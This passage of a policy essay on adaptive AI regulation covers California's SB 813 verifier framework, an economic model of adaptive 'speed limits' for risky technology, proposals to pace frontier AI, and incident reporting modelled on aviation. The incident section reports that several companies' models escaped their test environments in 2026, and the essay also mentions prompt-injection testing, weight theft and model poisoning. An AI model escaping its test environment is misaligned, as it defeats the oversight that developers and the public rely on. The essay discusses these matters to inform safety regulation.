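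A later version of California's SB 813 would have created a state commission to designate "independent verification organizations", which could be companies, non-profits, academic consortia or partnerships (California Legislature, *SB 813*). The Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6 on 30 August 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026), and it became law on 9 September (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* describes SB 813 as a state framework for qualified outside assessments of AI models, their risks and their safeguards, and as potentially the first of its kind in the United States. As described, the bill is closer to a licensing scheme for assessors than to a full regulatory market, in which companies must hire a private regulator.

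The immunity in the original bill would have given companies a strong reason to seek a certificate. It would also have stopped some victims from suing when a company didn't deserve its certificate. Amodei has since argued that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

### The most lenient verifier

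A company that chooses and pays its own verifier has a reason to pick a lenient one. Given the *BrowseSafe++* results, a verifier that tried only fixed attacks could pass an agent that a stricter verifier, using adaptive attacks, would reject.

If customers see only the word "certified", a lenient verifier will take business from a strict one, which will then have to relax its tests or close. Private verifiers may also be easy to capture. Carvão and colleagues list "revolving doors" as one way companies gain influence, with people moving between regulators and the firms they oversee. A verifier that depends on a handful of AI companies for its income is even more exposed to their influence.

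Supporters of regulatory markets can reply that the government would supervise the verifiers. It could attack a random sample of certified systems, publish each verifier's failure rate and revoke the licences of the worst verifiers. It could also assign verifiers to companies and pay them from pooled fees, though that would remove much of the competition between verifiers.

Rules on independence would help too. Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, as well as teams that depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their success. These are good rules, but Anthropic still picks the reviewers.

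Government supervision would work best for prompt injection, because officials can repeat an attack and compare the results. It would work much less well for weight theft. Serious thefts are probably rare and victims may not notice them, so a careless verifier could keep a clean record for years.

### A speed limit for technology

In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study how a regulator should control a risky technology while people are still learning about it. Using the technology more widely shows what it does, but society may then be unable to withdraw it. Waiting can also bring new evidence, but it delays the benefits. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a cap on how much a firm may scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives.

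In their model, a single firm chooses a technology level lₜ in each period t and can never lower it. The technology is either good (θ = 1) or bad (θ = 0), and nobody is sure which. Society's payoff in each period, v(θ, l), is zero at level 0, rises with l if the technology is good, and falls with l if it is bad.

The firm's payoff is g(v(θ, l)), where g is increasing and convex, and g(0) = 0. Because g is convex, the firm is more willing to take risks than society is. For example, it may keep all the gains but bear only a tenth of the harm. The firm also knows at least as much about the technology as the regulator does, and the regulator doesn't know how much more the firm knows.

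The regulator sets a cap cₜ on the level lₜ in each period. The firm pays nothing if it stays within the cap and faces an infinite fine if it goes over, which amounts to a ban. To find the caps, the regulator works out which levels it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. These levels maximise the expected value of Σ βᵗ⁻¹v(θ, lₜ), where β is between 0 and 1 and gives less weight to later periods. The regulator can raise the cap after good news, but after bad news it can only hold it where it is, because the firm can't undo what it has already done.

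### What the two theorems prove

According to the first theorem, no rule in the model, including taxes and fixed caps, gives society a higher worst-case expected payoff than the adaptive speed limit. The worst case covers everything the firm might know and all the preferences the model allows.

The proof starts with a firm that knows no more than the regulator. For such a firm, no rule can do better than the regulator choosing the levels itself, and the speed limit does equally well. A firm that knows more may stay below the cap. Because the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, any evidence bad enough to slow the firm would also make society want to slow down. The firm's extra knowledge therefore can't reduce society's expected payoff below the guarantee.

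The second theorem proves that, when there is a finite number of technology levels, φ* is the only time-consistent rule that gives the best worst-case guarantee. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where it could switch to another rule that does at least as well against every possible firm and better against some. Time consistency is useful in practice because it gives a company less reason to bet that the regulator will change the rule.

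### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a firm can release an AI agent at level 0 (no release), 1 (limited) or 4 (full) in each of two years. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper. A good agent is worth 1 a year to society at level 1 and 4 at level 4. A bad agent does 1 a year of harm at level 1 and 16 at level 4, because a widely used agent gives attackers far more to steal. The agent has a 70% chance of being good, and everyone learns whether it is before the second year. The firm keeps all the gains but pays for a tenth of the harm, and β is 0.9.

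In the first year, a full release gives society an expected payoff of 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 16 = −2. But over both years the firm expects 4.41 from an immediate full release and only 3.16 from starting small, so without a rule it releases the agent in full.

With an adaptive limit, the regulator sets the first cap at 1, which gives society 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4. It then raises the cap to 4 if the agent is good and leaves it at 1 if the agent is bad. The expected payoff in the second year is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 2.5, and the total is 0.4 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.65.

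| Rule | Level in year 1 | Level in year 2 | Society's expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 4 | 4 | −3.80 |
| Permanent ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed cap of 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Adaptive speed limit | 1 | 4 if good, 1 if bad | 2.65 |

If the firm secretly knew from the start which kind of agent it had, it would hold back a bad one entirely, and society's expected total would rise to 3.22. The right cap depends heavily on the regulator's first estimate. If the regulator put the chance of a good agent at 95% instead of 70%, it should allow a full release at once.

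### What would a speed limit measure?

The model uses a single number for the level of the technology, but AI has no obvious equivalent. A measure based on computation would go out of date, as the EU's 10²⁵ threshold does, and tests of abilities can give ambiguous results, as Anthropic found.

For AI security, the most practical measure may be how widely an agent is used. A regulator could limit how many people's money or messages a new agent can reach, then raise the limit if skilled attackers mostly fail. The furniture retailer could do the same by letting its assistant refund only cheap cushions for the first month.

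The assumption that nobody can go back is accurate for stolen or openly published weights, but less so for closed models, which a company can still withdraw, although customers who depend on them will complain.

Amodei has proposed limits measured in time. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that includes speed limits on AI systems improving their successors. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help to improve the next one, while the proposed legislation would set the wait at 60 to 90 days.

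A 14-day wait would allow at most 26 rounds of improvement a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow between four and six. A fixed wait wouldn't limit the size of each improvement, so a company could make fewer but larger ones. It also lacks the main feature of Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule, which is that the rule changes when new evidence arrives.

Johnson reports that Amodei also suggested either limiting the computing power used for AI research or blocking new models until matching safeguards exist. Amodei prefers blocking models because it rewards companies for making safer technology. This option would in effect be a capability trigger, with a federal body deciding when a pause is needed. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

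### Who sets the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the AI industry police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A company in the lead may benefit if the law makes its competitors slow down too. This is a good reason not to let Amodei set the speed limits, but not a reason to reject them, because a legislature could set stricter or looser ones. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them.

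A more serious difficulty is that their model has only one firm. A company that slows down may achieve little if a rival carries on, and a national law could bind every domestic company but not a laboratory abroad. As Mowshowitz summarises it, Amodei would seek coordination with China while keeping export controls, and argues that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. A single 60-day wait might fit within that lead, but a wait before every new model could gradually use it up.

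Some experts doubt that the danger justifies any of this. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, wrote that AI companies were jumping on a "hype train" about self-improving AI. Koh and Sanguanmoo also think the 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because continued scaling taught people a lot without causing significant harm. Their theorems are compatible with a cap so high that it restricts nobody for now.

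### Learning from incidents, as aviation does

Aviation has a well-developed way of turning failures into new rules. In the United States, airlines must report accidents and serious incidents, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and publishes recommendations. The Federal Aviation Administration can then order operators of an aircraft type to inspect or replace a part. NASA has also collected confidential reports of near misses since 1976, and people who promptly report an honest mistake can usually avoid a penalty. Later reports help show whether a new rule worked.

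Reporting is the most developed part of this loop for AI, because the EU and California require it of some developers and New York soon will. But the Hugging Face breach exposed gaps in the definitions.

AI incidents rarely get an independent investigation. OpenAI itself wrote the main public account of the breach, and no public body is responsible for investigating each serious AI incident and publishing the causes.

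Companies also lack a reliable way to warn one another. Johnson reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026. A quick warning after the first escape could have led the other companies to check their own tests. Experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked better sharing of information and incidents second in importance for AI security and sixth in cost-effectiveness. MITRE's ATLAS publishes case studies, but a public catalogue is poorly suited to sharing urgent details that attackers could use.

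Changing the rules is the slowest part of adapting regulation. The EU's AI Office can demand changes to a particular large model, but it can't issue a quick technical order to everyone who uses a vulnerable type of agent. Legislators could let a regulator issue temporary security orders that expire unless the regulator confirms them after consultation. This would be faster than the EU's delegated acts, though courts would need to be able to overturn a bad order quickly.

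### Accidents that nobody can afford to learn from

A weakness of incident reporting is that rules usually improve only after someone has been harmed. That may be tolerable when the harm is a false refund, but the first theft of a powerful model could do permanent damage. Supporters can answer that warnings often come before serious failures. OpenAI had warnings for weeks before the Hugging Face breach. If it had been obliged to report near misses, an outside investigator could have asked why the test was still running.

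Companies will report near misses only if it isn't too risky for them. A law could keep prompt reports confidential and reduce the regulator's fines for companies that make them, while leaving victims free to sue. Some attacks would still go unreported because nobody noticed them. Unlike a plane crash, a poisoned recruitment model may go unnoticed for years while it favours the wrong applicants.

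Because many AI products depend on the same few models, a single report about one model's weakness can help thousands of businesses.

### The four proposals compared

| Proposal | What triggers a change | Who decides | What it needs | Main objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability triggers | A test shows a dangerous ability | At present, mostly the developer; under a law, a regulator | Clear tests and safeguards that work | Developers can move the trigger when it becomes expensive | A law can fix it for all domestic rivals, though tests may stay unclear |
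| Regulatory markets | Verifiers learn of a new attack, or the government changes the required outcome | Private verifiers, under government licence | Measurable outcomes and enough competent verifiers | Companies will choose the most lenient verifier | The government can re-test systems and withdraw licences, but hidden thefts are hard to count |
| Adaptive speed limits | New evidence from use or from waiting | A regulator | A measure of scale, a starting estimate of the risk, and enforcement | Rivals abroad may not slow down | A law can bind domestic firms, and governments can seek agreements with other countries |
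| Incident-driven revision | An incident or near miss | A regulator, advised by independent investigators | Honest reports, investigators and quick legal powers | The first serious incident may be irreversible | Near misses can give a warning, if companies notice and report them |
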